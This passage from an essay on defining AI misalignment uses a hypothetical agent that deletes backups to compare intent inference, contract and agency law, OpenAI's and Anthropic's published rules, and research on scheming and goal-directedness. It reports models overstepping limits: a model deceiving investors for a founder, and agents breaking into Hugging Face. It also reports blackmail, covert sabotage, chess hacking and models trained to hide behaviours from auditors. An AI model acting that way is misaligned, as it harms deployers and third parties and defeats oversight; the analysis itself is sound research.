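One remedy they propose is for the agent to take the task from the instruction and use inference mainly to fill in conditions on it, such as "don't break vases". Their experiments give this some support. When the algorithm overestimated how long Alice had been active, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at inferring tasks she wanted done. They also suggest that the robot could tell Alice about a conflict and ask her to resolve it. Developers can also limit an agent's initiative through written rules.

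The division is harder to maintain when an agent serves several people. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that learns from several humans with different preferences and tries to maximise their total reward. Each person then has a reason to exaggerate, because misleading the robot may shift the outcome in their favour. The paper explores how far this incentive shrinks when people have to bear the consequences of their own misleading choices. An administrator and a finance department who disagree about old records could each give the agent evidence that looks sincere, and the agent couldn't work out whom to serve just by inferring more accurately what either of them wants.

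### Understanding without the motive to help

People who locate the fault in an agent's goals can accept that instructions are evidence of what is wanted and still object that knowing what someone wants is different from wanting to provide it. Assistance games assume that the robot wants to provide it, because they define the robot's reward as the human's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in their paper on these games, contrast AI with human employees, who have desires of their own, and attribute misalignment in AI entirely to the robot knowing less than the human about her objective. On this view, designers who could specify the right reward could program it in. Experiments on goal misgeneralisation, most of them later, showed that an agent can learn a different goal even when its reward is correct.

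Grice noticed that people can cooperate without sharing ultimate aims. Two people may work together to repair a car, and understand each other perfectly, while each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded.

The disk calculation shows how little the deployer gains from good inference if the agent's motive is wrong. Suppose the agent correctly puts *q* at 5% but cares only about her approval at the end of the job, and there is a 1% chance that she will notice missing backups by then. A loss of 100 to her then counts as an expected loss of 1 to the agent. The agent values deleting at 0.90 and asking at 0.45, so it deletes, even though deleting is worth −4.05 to her. Telling the agent more about her intentions would make *q* more accurate but would not remove this difference between its valuation and hers.

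Defenders can reply that the models describe what developers should aim for, and that training an agent to adopt that aim is a separate task. They can also point out that many failures are misreadings, and that better inference is the right fix for those. But training an agent to ask questions would not be enough by itself. If the people or programs that score its work penalise interruptions and rarely discover lost files, they will teach it to prefer deleting files to asking, even if it knows what the deployer would have said.

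## The view that public rules, not private intentions, should set the standard

In the views discussed so far, the standard for an agent's behavior is what its deployer privately meant. But neither the agent nor anyone who later investigates the deletion can read her mind. Her account may not settle the matter, because once the backups are gone she will sincerely feel that she always meant to protect them. An alternative is to ask what a reasonable agent in the same role, with the same information, would have thought it was allowed to do. The agent can apply that standard before it acts, and an investigator can apply it later without first establishing the agent's internal goal.

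### Why contracts between people have gaps

People already rely on such a standard when they delegate work to each other. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare the reward a designer gives an AI to a contract between an employer and a worker. The ideal is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that sets what the worker receives for every action in every state of the world. Economists and lawyers concluded decades ago that people can rarely write one.

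The parties to a contract may not foresee every circumstance, or may decide that covering the unlikely ones isn't worth it. Some facts are also hard to describe unambiguously or prove in court. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" is incomplete, because neither side intends the seller to deliver after a hurricane destroys the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. Parties who expect to know more later may also leave gaps deliberately, planning to renegotiate or to let a court settle the question if it comes up.

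Most of these reasons also apply to rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard misspecified rewards as routine and largely unavoidable. The reasons apply at least as well to instructions. An administrator who types four words to an agent is sensibly saving effort, provided that something else supplies the missing details.

Contracts between people include implied terms, which are obligations that courts or custom read into an agreement although nobody wrote them down. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day a vase stands in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would ignore the vase.

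An agent that treats instructions as evidence would ask whether this employer values the vase, while the worker can ask whether people in general would condemn her for breaking it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat these as separate research problems, because preferences belong to individuals, while norms emerge from group behavior and do not reduce to anyone's preferences. In the server case, the agent would ask whether people who run servers think it acceptable to delete a large, unexamined folder without checking. That question has a fairly clear answer even if the agent knows nothing about this administrator.

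The answer can change with the setting. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase, unless it is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods. The paper therefore argues against building one community's norms into an AI, which would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. An AI would instead need the human ability to work out what a community would condemn in a given situation. Language models have acquired much of this ability from human text since the paper appeared in 2018.

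An AI that knows what people would condemn must also treat their condemnation as a reason not to act. Courts and employers can penalize a human worker, who also has a conscience. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that outside penalties would transfer easily to AI. They propose an artificial counterpart to conscience, in which the system assigns a loss to any action it predicts people would judge wrongful.

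The earlier disk calculation shows why a built-in penalty might work better than a fine. The agent that cared only about its deployer's approval valued deleting the folder at 0.90 and asking at 0.45. A built-in penalty above 0.45 for deleting the folder without permission would make it ask. A fine that applied only when the deployer discovered a harmful deletion would have to exceed 900, because someone wants the files in only 5% of cases and she notices the loss in only 1% of those.

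### The test of actual authority

Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, has a test for what an agent may do when its instructions don't cover a situation. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the common law, sets it out in section 2.02. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands those words, conduct and objectives when it decides how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret the principal, given the context, the agent's duty of loyalty, and the facts the agent has notice of.

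Notice includes facts that the agent knows, has reason to know, or should know in order to do its duty, so an agent can't widen its authority by choosing not to look. Because the test applies at the moment of decision, a deployer can't withdraw authority retroactively if she later discovers what she had really wanted.

On the server, emptying a cache is plainly incidental to freeing space. A reasonable administrator would also know that old, untouched folders often hold backups and that deletion is permanent, so they would look inside the folders before deleting them. The table compares the test's results for the four explanations of the deletion with the results under Christiano's definition of alignment.

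| What happened | Christiano's definition | Actual authority |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: a note on the server wrongly promised a second copy | Aligned | Had authority, because its belief was reasonable |
| Inference failure: an unread file identified the only backups | Aligned but mistaken | Had none, because it should have read the file |
| Goal conflict: it knew, and deleted them anyway | Misaligned | Had none |
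| Execution failure: it was clearing a cache and followed a link | Aligned but mistaken | Had authority to clear the cache only, so the question is whether it took enough care |

The main disagreement is over the unread file. Christiano would excuse an honest misreading, but the legal test is whether the misreading was reasonable. An investigator can often determine that from the log and the contents of the server. But the test can establish that an agent exceeded its permission without distinguishing an inference failure from a goal conflict, which need different repairs.

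The test is also not fully public, because a private meaning prevails if the agent knows it. If an administrator always calls the backup folder "the junk" and the agent knows this, an order to protect the junk means to protect the backups, even if a stranger would read it differently.

Applying the test to software is only an analogy, because the *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so a program can't be a legal agent. Legal scholars have nevertheless begun to use agency law to analyse AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), Noam Kolt applies it to problems such as discretion and loyalty, and doubts that the usual incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act so fast and at such scale.

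### What OpenAI's Model Spec tells an agent to do

Two AI developers have published long documents that work partly as collections of implied terms. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that models rarely know a user's full situation or intent, so the company writes down defaults as a "best guess" for when nobody has stated a preference. Publishing the defaults also helps people tell whether a surprising behaviour is a fault or a deliberate choice.

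In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave an example very similar to the disk case. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI listed this under "misaligned goals" even though it described the cause as a misunderstanding, so it used the term more broadly than Christiano does.

That version told models to respect both the letter and the spirit of instructions by considering the context and the plausible unstated goals of everyone involved, including third parties. To avoid asking trivial questions, a model should assume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". OpenAI's standard therefore describes a reasonable user, rather than the reasonable agent of agency law.

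OpenAI also limited what a model may do with its guesses about unstated intentions. A model may act on a goal only by means that its instructions state outright or logically require. When someone asks for help with a difficult colleague, for instance, the model can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague itself. It also may not adopt aims of its own, such as avoiding shutdown, gathering resources or enforcing the law. So a model can use an unstated intention to decide how to carry out a task, but not to give itself a new task. Shah and colleagues proposed a similar division for their algorithm.

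For longer jobs, the agent and the user must share a "scope of autonomy", which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compares to a consultant's scope of work. The scope determines which subgoals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when the agent must stop to ask. It also has a time limit, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The agent may not exceed the scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest. But OpenAI warned against making scopes too narrow, because users who have to confirm every trivial step may start approving everything by habit.

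Within the scope, the agent should keep side effects small and prefer reversible steps. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead so the user can recover any it chose by mistake. An agent that worked this way on the server would have moved the folder or asked about it.

The Spec's protection against malicious text fits the disk case awkwardly. By default, nothing a model reads through a tool has authority, including a file marked "do not delete" in the folder. The agent could still treat the file as evidence of what the administrator wants. OpenAI clarified in the same version that models may sometimes give relevant tool output implicit authority, if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

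OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, after updates in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new version makes faithfulness to human intent one of five core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it also adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what people want.

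*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model that reads instructions only literally will fail in cases its users did not anticipate. OpenAI also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgement with its own. A model should therefore raise overlooked consequences with the user, without treating its prediction of what they would decide as a decision they have made. This limits the view that instructions are evidence of what the user wants. An agent that is 95% sure the administrator would approve of the deletion has a good reason to suggest it, but does not yet have her approval.

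The revision also moved the rule about side effects from the highest level of authority, which users cannot override, to one they can override explicitly. An administrator can now tell the agent to delete freely and not worry about recovery. Mowshowitz regrets the change but relays an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. The rule still protects an administrator who only types "free up disk space", because she has not overridden it.

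### What Anthropic's constitution tells an agent to do

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement than on rules and asks Claude to consider several layers of what a person wants. Immediate desires are the specific outcomes the person is asking for, which Claude should interpret neither too literally nor too liberally. Final goals are the deeper reasons for the request. Background desiderata are unstated standards that a response should meet, which the person might not mention even if asked about their goals. For example, a programmer who asks for help with code probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language.

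The administrator's immediate desire is more free space, and the final goal is a working server. Keeping anything irreplaceable is a background expectation. Anthropic's closest term for such unstated constraints is "background desiderata."

The constitution also suggests that Claude ask what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in its position, then adjust for the ways it differs from a person. This test resembles the reasonable-agent standard in agency law but is stricter, since a reasonable agent need only be competent and loyal.

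| Where the instruction is silent | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| What the person probably wants | Assume an average, reasonable person unless the context suggests otherwise | Find the most plausible reading of their desires, goals and background expectations |
| A further problem the agent notices | Raise it, and don't act outside the agreed scope | Point it out, but don't necessarily fix it |
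| A step that nobody can undo | Prefer a reversible route and confirm costly steps | Pause before destructive actions, but otherwise look for ways to keep working |
| Signs of wrongdoing by the user | Don't act as an enforcer of law or morality | For now, treat unauthorised whistleblowing as ruled out |

Both documents condemn the deletion of the backups, and they differ more in method than in results. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action, in contrast to Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the gap may have widened in October 2026. Outsiders can check a rule more easily, but an appeal to character may cover more unforeseen situations. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give this some support, since examples that explained Claude's values worked better than examples alone, though the experiments did not compare the two companies' approaches.

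### Whose intention counts

So far the administrator has been the only person giving orders. In practice, an agent may have to reconcile its developer's rules, the standing instructions of the company that operates it, and the requests of whoever is using it. OpenAI ranks its own fixed rules first, then its adjustable ones, then the operator's instructions (OpenAI calls operators "developers"), then the user's. Anthropic generally has Claude trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, but this ranking isn't strict. Users keep some protections that an operator can't remove. For example, Claude should always be willing to tell them what it can't help with, so they can seek help elsewhere.

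The ranking applies to unstated intentions as well as to explicit orders. In one of OpenAI's examples, an operator tells a model only that it is an agent for a recipe app that gives culinary advice. When a user asks for the latest sports news, the model should decline because the request goes against the spirit of the operator's instructions. The operator's inferred wish thus outranks the user's explicit request. This is a sensible guess for a recipe app, but if the operator wouldn't have minded, the refusal loses them a little goodwill without any benefit.

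If the company that runs the server has told the agent to keep customer records for seven years, and an employee asks it to delete last year's, the company's instruction takes priority under both documents. The ranking works less well when the conflict is over who may speak for the company. Lynch and colleagues simulated such a conflict with a founder, Marcus, who was hiding from investors a payment to himself. The company's lawyer had told him in writing not to send investors a notice until she had approved the figure. In one run, GPT-5.5 sent the notice to all 11 investors before she had approved it. It then found her instruction in the company's files but kept helping Marcus. It drafted a reply to an investor's question that left out the $35,000 payment, removed the line recording that payment, and refused only when Marcus asked it to rewrite the board minutes.

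Under OpenAI's ranking, Marcus was the user, and the lawyer's message was text in a file with no authority of its own. A human employee would owe loyalty to the company, and a reasonable one would have taken the message as a sign that Marcus might not be entitled to give such orders. The Model Spec also includes rules against some harmful requests and guidance to consider third parties, so the investors have protections besides the ranking. But the ranking does not help an agent recognise that a user may lack the right to give an order.

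In another run, GPT-5.5 passed its findings to the lawyer and, after Marcus had told it to stop, warned the investors while he was away. This too breaks OpenAI's rules, which forbid a model to act as an enforcer, though many people would sympathise with what it did. OpenAI defends the general principle by arguing that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. That restraint leaves people like the investors worse off, though they never agreed to the ranking.

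A public standard also has to exist before anyone can apply it. Lynch and colleagues report that Google has published nothing comparable to Claude's constitution for Gemini, so they used Claude's constitution for reference points when they judged Gemini's secret interference with an experiment. Secret sabotage is wrong by almost any standard, so the choice made little difference. In a less clear case, it would be hard to hold a model to rules its developer had never adopted.

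### Gaps in the rules themselves

One objection is that these documents are incomplete too. OpenAI concedes that a written constitution can't anticipate every case and compares later interpretation to case law. But an agent on a server has to interpret the rules alone, without the two parties and right of appeal present in a contract dispute in court, and it may delete something before anyone can correct its interpretation. OpenAI can revise the document afterwards, but that helps only later users.

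Readers also disagree about what a written rule requires. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues borrowed two remedies from law. They revised ambiguous rules, and they gave interpreters guidance like the canons that judges use to read statutes. Each remedy made a panel of interpreters more consistent across 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations, but a whole panel can still agree on a reading that the drafters never meant. Worked examples could make the intended reading clearer, but Mowshowitz complains that in many of OpenAI's new ones, several considerations already settle the answer, so readers learn little from them about hard cases.

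Defenders can reply that a general rule covers many more cases than a list. "Prefer steps that you can reverse" protects the backups without mentioning them, and would protect many other things the administrator forgot. The remaining gaps tend to be conflicts between rules. OpenAI told models to default to inaction if two of its highest-level rules conflict, which is safe when waiting does little harm but much less safe when the server is about to fail.

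It can also be unclear which models a document covers. OpenAI has not said whether it meant the Model Spec to govern the models it was running in an internal evaluation when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

### Standards without a shared life or liability

The reasonable-person standard works among people partly because they have similar experience and something to lose. An agent has no savings or career to lose, and it may meet situations no human worker has faced, such as managing a thousand servers at once. The law can instead hold the developer or operator liable, which gives them a reason to train the agent better or restrict its access. That may protect deployers in general, but it doesn't give the agent its own reason to respect a limit.

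Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission in the October 2026 version of the Model Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. OpenAI had said earlier in the year that models may fall short because training can lag behind a revision, can't cover every situation, and can accidentally teach the opposite of a rule or produce goal misgeneralisation. People who blame misalignment on the agent's goals can therefore accept the whole case for public standards and still expect agents to break them.

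### When the standard fails this deployer

An agent can follow a public standard perfectly and still fail to do what its deployer wanted. Suppose the administrator's team copies everything to another site each night and treats any large folder on the server as disposable, but nobody has written this down. One night, with the disk nearly full, the agent finds a 600-gigabyte folder. It asks her whether to delete it and waits for an answer, as a careful professional would. She is asleep, so the disk fills and the server goes down. She would have wanted the agent to delete the folder, but it had no way of knowing that.

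Under contract law, she would be expected to say so if she wanted something unusual. Both developers' documents allow this, since she could have given the agent permission to delete large folders. The agency-law test would also have counted her private practice if the agent had known about it. This is easier than writing a complete instruction, because she has to describe only how her wishes differ from ordinary practice. But she has to know what ordinary practice is, and a team that has always treated its folders as disposable may never have noticed that other teams don't.

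## The view that neither intentions nor goals are definite enough

Public rules are appealing partly because private intentions are hard to establish. Some researchers go further and doubt that a deployer always has a definite intention, and others doubt that an agent has definite goals. If both doubts are justified, people who call the deletion of the backups misaligned may be describing a conflict between a definite intention and a definite goal that don't exist.

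### How an intention can appear after the damage

Großmann points out that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the person would have endorsed. The verdict on the deleted backups depends on which meaning one picks.

| Meaning of "intention" | In the disk case | Did the deletion comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Free up disk space | Yes |
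| Broader goal | Keep the server running | Yes, so far |
| Expected consequence | The agent empties some caches and old logs | No |
| Outcome she would have endorsed | More space, and nothing irreplaceable lost | No |

Once the backups are gone, the administrator will naturally pick one of the last two. If the folder had held rubbish, she would have been content with either of the first two, even though the agent would have done the same thing with the same information. Großmann concludes that unless someone fixes the relevant intention independently of the outcome, people can call almost any harmful consequence "unintended", and misalignment becomes a catch-all explanation for failure rather than something one can test for.

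Großmann proposes setting the target in advance, modeled on negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time and not simply by how it turned out. Suppose an AI system in 2000 had invented the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. It would reasonably have counted as aligned by the intentions and knowledge of the time. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a standard based on consequences would reclassify the same system as misaligned. Such a standard also has no natural end date, so judges in 2010 and 2040 could reach opposite verdicts on a system that had not changed.

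This remedy causes a problem for a definition based on unstated intentions. If the administrator writes down what she intends, she will leave out the backups, as she did the first time, and the agent that deleted them will count as aligned. If she doesn't write it down, she will struggle to prove later what she intended. A sceptic can therefore say that the definition depends either on instructions after all or on how the deployer felt after seeing the damage.

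### Deployers with no view, and organisations with several

Sometimes the deployer never formed an intention that could be written down. Chin and colleagues observe that goals can be vague or ill-defined, and that people may never articulate them. Suppose the agent finds ten years of chat messages from former employees, which its deployer has never thought about. If asked, she might say to delete them, or to keep them if a colleague had just mentioned a lawsuit. Asking her would create an intention, so her answer would be poor evidence of what she meant when she typed the instruction.

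Organisations have the opposite difficulty, because they can contain several intentions. In Chin and colleagues' terms, a collective that sets goals may contain "sub-entities" with goals of their own, and it can lose the ability to set goals if its members can't come together to choose them. The finance department may want to keep old records while the privacy officer wants to delete them, and the company may never have decided which to do.

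*Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) measures such disagreement by defining misalignment within a group, on a given issue, as the probability that two randomly chosen members hold incompatible goals. The members can be people, AI agents or both. Suppose that of ten employees, five want the old records kept, three want them deleted and two have no view. Of the 45 possible pairs, 15 combine a keeper with a deleter, so the score is one third. An agent would conflict with five employees if it deleted the records and with three if it kept them. Whether it conflicted with "the company's intention" can't be determined until someone specifies whose intention counts.

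The model also illustrates the problem of missing intentions. Kierans and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that someone with no goal on an issue conflicts with nobody. If none of the ten employees had ever thought about the records, an agent could do anything with them and the score would stay at zero. Yet some of the worst things an agent could do are ones that nobody in the company has imagined.

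Intentions can also change, and an agent may help to change them. After a year of automatic clean-ups, an administrator may stop caring about old files that she would once have insisted on keeping. Großmann calls this "performative target shift". An agent can therefore influence the standard by which people later judge it.

### Clear cases and a question fixed in advance

These arguments show that some cases are unclear, but they don't show that the concept is useless. Courts decide every day whether people intended what they did, without an agreed theory of intention. Großmann's own paper contains a clear case, in a quotation from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and then argued for continuing. The agent stated this limit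 during the attack, so nobody had to infer it from the damage.

The same question can settle many cases in which nobody stated the limit. Would the deployer have refused if, just before acting, the agent had told her what it was about to do and everything relevant that it knew or could easily have found out? If the agent could easily have learned that the folder held the only backups, she plainly would have refused. If there had been a note on the server about a second copy that didn't exist, and nothing contradicted the note, she would have agreed. The deletion would then not have gone against her intention, though she regrets it now. The people who ran the imaginary system in 2000 would also have agreed to the Transformer.

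This differs from asking what outcome she would have endorsed, because the question includes only information available at the time. It also avoids the sceptic's dilemma. Even if the administrator wrote nothing about this folder, there can be evidence from before the deletion of how she would have answered, such as a subscription to backup software or an earlier refusal to delete something similar. An investigator could also ask other administrators who do not know the outcome, though their answers would show only what people in her position tend to say.

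The question has no answer when the deployer would have hesitated, or would have said different things depending on the wording. The chat messages are such a case, so she had no intention for the agent to violate, and any complaint has to rest on a public standard. In the company that cannot agree about old records, the question has an answer only if some procedure settles who gets to give it. Großmann raises a similar problem about values. A fair process for choosing principles is more plausible than a single correct set of values, but someone still has to define a fair process.

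### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

Doubts about the agent's side of the definition often start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. One can predict what a thing will do from its physics, by assuming it works as designed, or by treating it as a rational agent that does what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Dennett called the last of these the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win and can see the threat to its queen. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be something whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts.

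On this account, goals are real but can be less definite than people assume. If "it wants the deployer to be happy" and "it wants a good report at the end of the job" predict an agent's behaviour equally well in every situation, there may be no further fact about which goal it has.

Language models raise an additional difficulty, because the same model can behave like many different agents. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) adopt a description of models as "role play machines", which have no single character but take on whichever one the prompt calls for. They compare a model to an accomplished actor who can play a gangster or an autocrat convincingly, even when improvising. We learn nothing important about what the actor wants from the fact that his character would betray his friends, and we cannot use it to predict what he will do after the performance.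 Summerfield and colleagues therefore object to researchers saying that a model was "pretending" to share its trainers' aims. Someone who pretends keeps a real identity alongside the false one, and it is unclear what that could mean for a system with no identity of its own.

The comparison with an actor is less reassuring when the agent has tools, because an agent playing a ruthless employee can send real emails. An agent also has no obvious equivalent of leaving the stage, since each deployment begins with another prompt that casts it in some role. A deployer needs to know how widely a role persists across the settings where she might use the model.

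### Lessons from research on ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, mainly criticize research on "scheming", in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers thought they were close to talking with animals. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed. He found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange, with no grammar.

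They argue that research on scheming has similar faults, because it relies on anecdotes, lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has little theory of what would count as evidence, and describes its results in language that assumes beliefs and desires. Researchers in one chess study reported that models often hacked the game to beat a stronger program. OpenAI's o3 did try to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacks, because these might be meant to confuse the opponent, so a model that simply played badly could have been counted as hacking.

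They also suggest a test for whether a result depends on a menacing story. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, and the model wavers between them. Nobody would cite this as evidence of a threat to humanity, yet many experiments that set a task against a shutdown order have the same structure. The wavering is evidence of contradictory instructions in both cases, though only the shutdown case would worry a deployer.

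The paper does not claim that scheming is impossible, and it asks for better experiments because it takes the risk seriously. Some later work meets its demands. Lynch and colleagues changed only what a label would be used for, keeping the unchanged version as a control, and found that the models' labels changed too. DeepMind's shutdown study tested the mundane explanation directly and found it largely correct.

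### Whether failures are systematic or erratic

Even with good controls, an agent's failures might follow no goal at all. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They gave each model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour lies from the correct behaviour, and variance is how much individual attempts scatter around that average. Their measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and approaches 1 if its mistakes are all inconsistent.

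The measure is easiest to follow in the coding tasks, where small programs called unit tests check whether an agent has repaired software. If the agent's code passes a given test in a fraction *p* of runs, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the variance by the error gives *p*.

| Runs passed, out of 30 | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
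|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

For a single test, then, the measure equals the success rate. Over many tests, it can differ between agents with the same average score. An agent that always passes one test and always fails another has an average score of 50% and an incoherence of 0%, while an agent that passes each test half the time has the same score but an incoherence of 50%.

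The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. These are models from 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question were more incoherent than those with less, though both groups were about equally accurate. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers almost from one sample to the next.

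Model size had a less consistent effect. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, with a noisy trend. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

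Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI coherently pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The results fit a sceptical view of goals, but the measure compares separate runs, so it provides little evidence about what happens within one. Suppose an agent deletes the backups in 3 of 30 runs, and each time carries out a careful plan to get past the folder's protection. If each run is scored as pass or fail, the agent's errors would be 90% incoherent. By the same arithmetic, Claude Opus 4's blackmail in 96 of 100 runs would be 4% incoherent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's concealed interference in 11 of 20 runs would be 45% incoherent. The 45% figure does not make the interference any less purposeful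 in the runs where it happened. The difference between long and short attempts might also arise because, on some questions, a long argument can make more wrong answers plausible than a short one can.

The researchers also note that their method is hard to apply to open-ended or hidden goals, because measuring bias requires a known correct answer. They believe that what training rewarded in their tasks had no serious flaw. Where the reward is wrong, they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong target more reliably. They therefore recommend more work on misspecified goals.

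### Measuring whether an agent pursues a goal

Other experiments look for goals more directly. A poor result can mean that an agent lacked the ability to reach a goal or that it did not fully pursue it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

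goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result for its abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could take as many measurements of each block as it liked, but they were noisy. The researchers first tested how accurately the model could estimate a height when that was its only job, and used the result to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. If choosing blocks at random gives 15 centimetres on average and full use of the model's abilities would give 18, a model that reaches 17 scores two thirds.

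No model was fully goal-directed on this task. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger job, and one wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but kept measuring only once. The ranking of models stayed roughly the same across four tasks, and it largely matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Encouragement such as "really go for it" helped only somewhat. This suggests a fairly stable trait that is distinct from ability. However, the method covers only goals given in the prompt. Ngo and colleagues worry about goals that come from training, and such a goal could itself cause a model to score badly here.

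A competing influence of that kind appeared in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which the model GPT-OSS-20B had to move through grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance, as one would expect if it was pursuing the goal rather than following a habit tied to the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. Whether one calls this a second goal or a habit, it led the agent to depart from its instruction in a predictable way.

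Arghal and colleagues also trained a small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity, which it did with about 70% accuracy. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, although some would match by chance because there are only four possible moves. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore have been competent attempts based on an inaccurate internal map of the grid.

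The researchers also cite a proof that differences between an agent's picture of the world and the world itself strictly limit what an observer can infer about its goals from its behaviour. Reading that picture directly could let the observer infer more. But altering the activity in a single layer of the network did not change the model's behaviour; only altering all layers at once had an effect. The researchers found information about where the goal was but did not establish how the model used it.

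### Looking for something a developer has hidden

If goals existed only in observers' descriptions of a model, an auditor who hadn't seen those descriptions should be unable to recover the goals. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran roughly this test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent acting as the auditor questioned each model, then made ten guesses about what was hidden. It succeeded if any guess was right.

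With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many fragments of plain text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. The results depended heavily on how the researchers had instilled the behaviour. With this tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing their behaviour. The tool helped only modestly on models trained on example conversations, and the benefit largely disappeared when the researchers used the stronger of their two methods for training the models not to confess.

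Auditors can thus sometimes recover a hidden pattern from the model alone, which is evidence against the idea that observers only project goals onto models. This evidence is limited, partly because flattery is more like a habit than a goal, although a secret loyalty is closer to what people fear. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often an auditor would mistakenly report a goal in an ordinary model. And because the auditor so often missed behaviours that were present, failing to find one is weak evidence that a model has none.

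### Which claims survive if a goal is only a pattern

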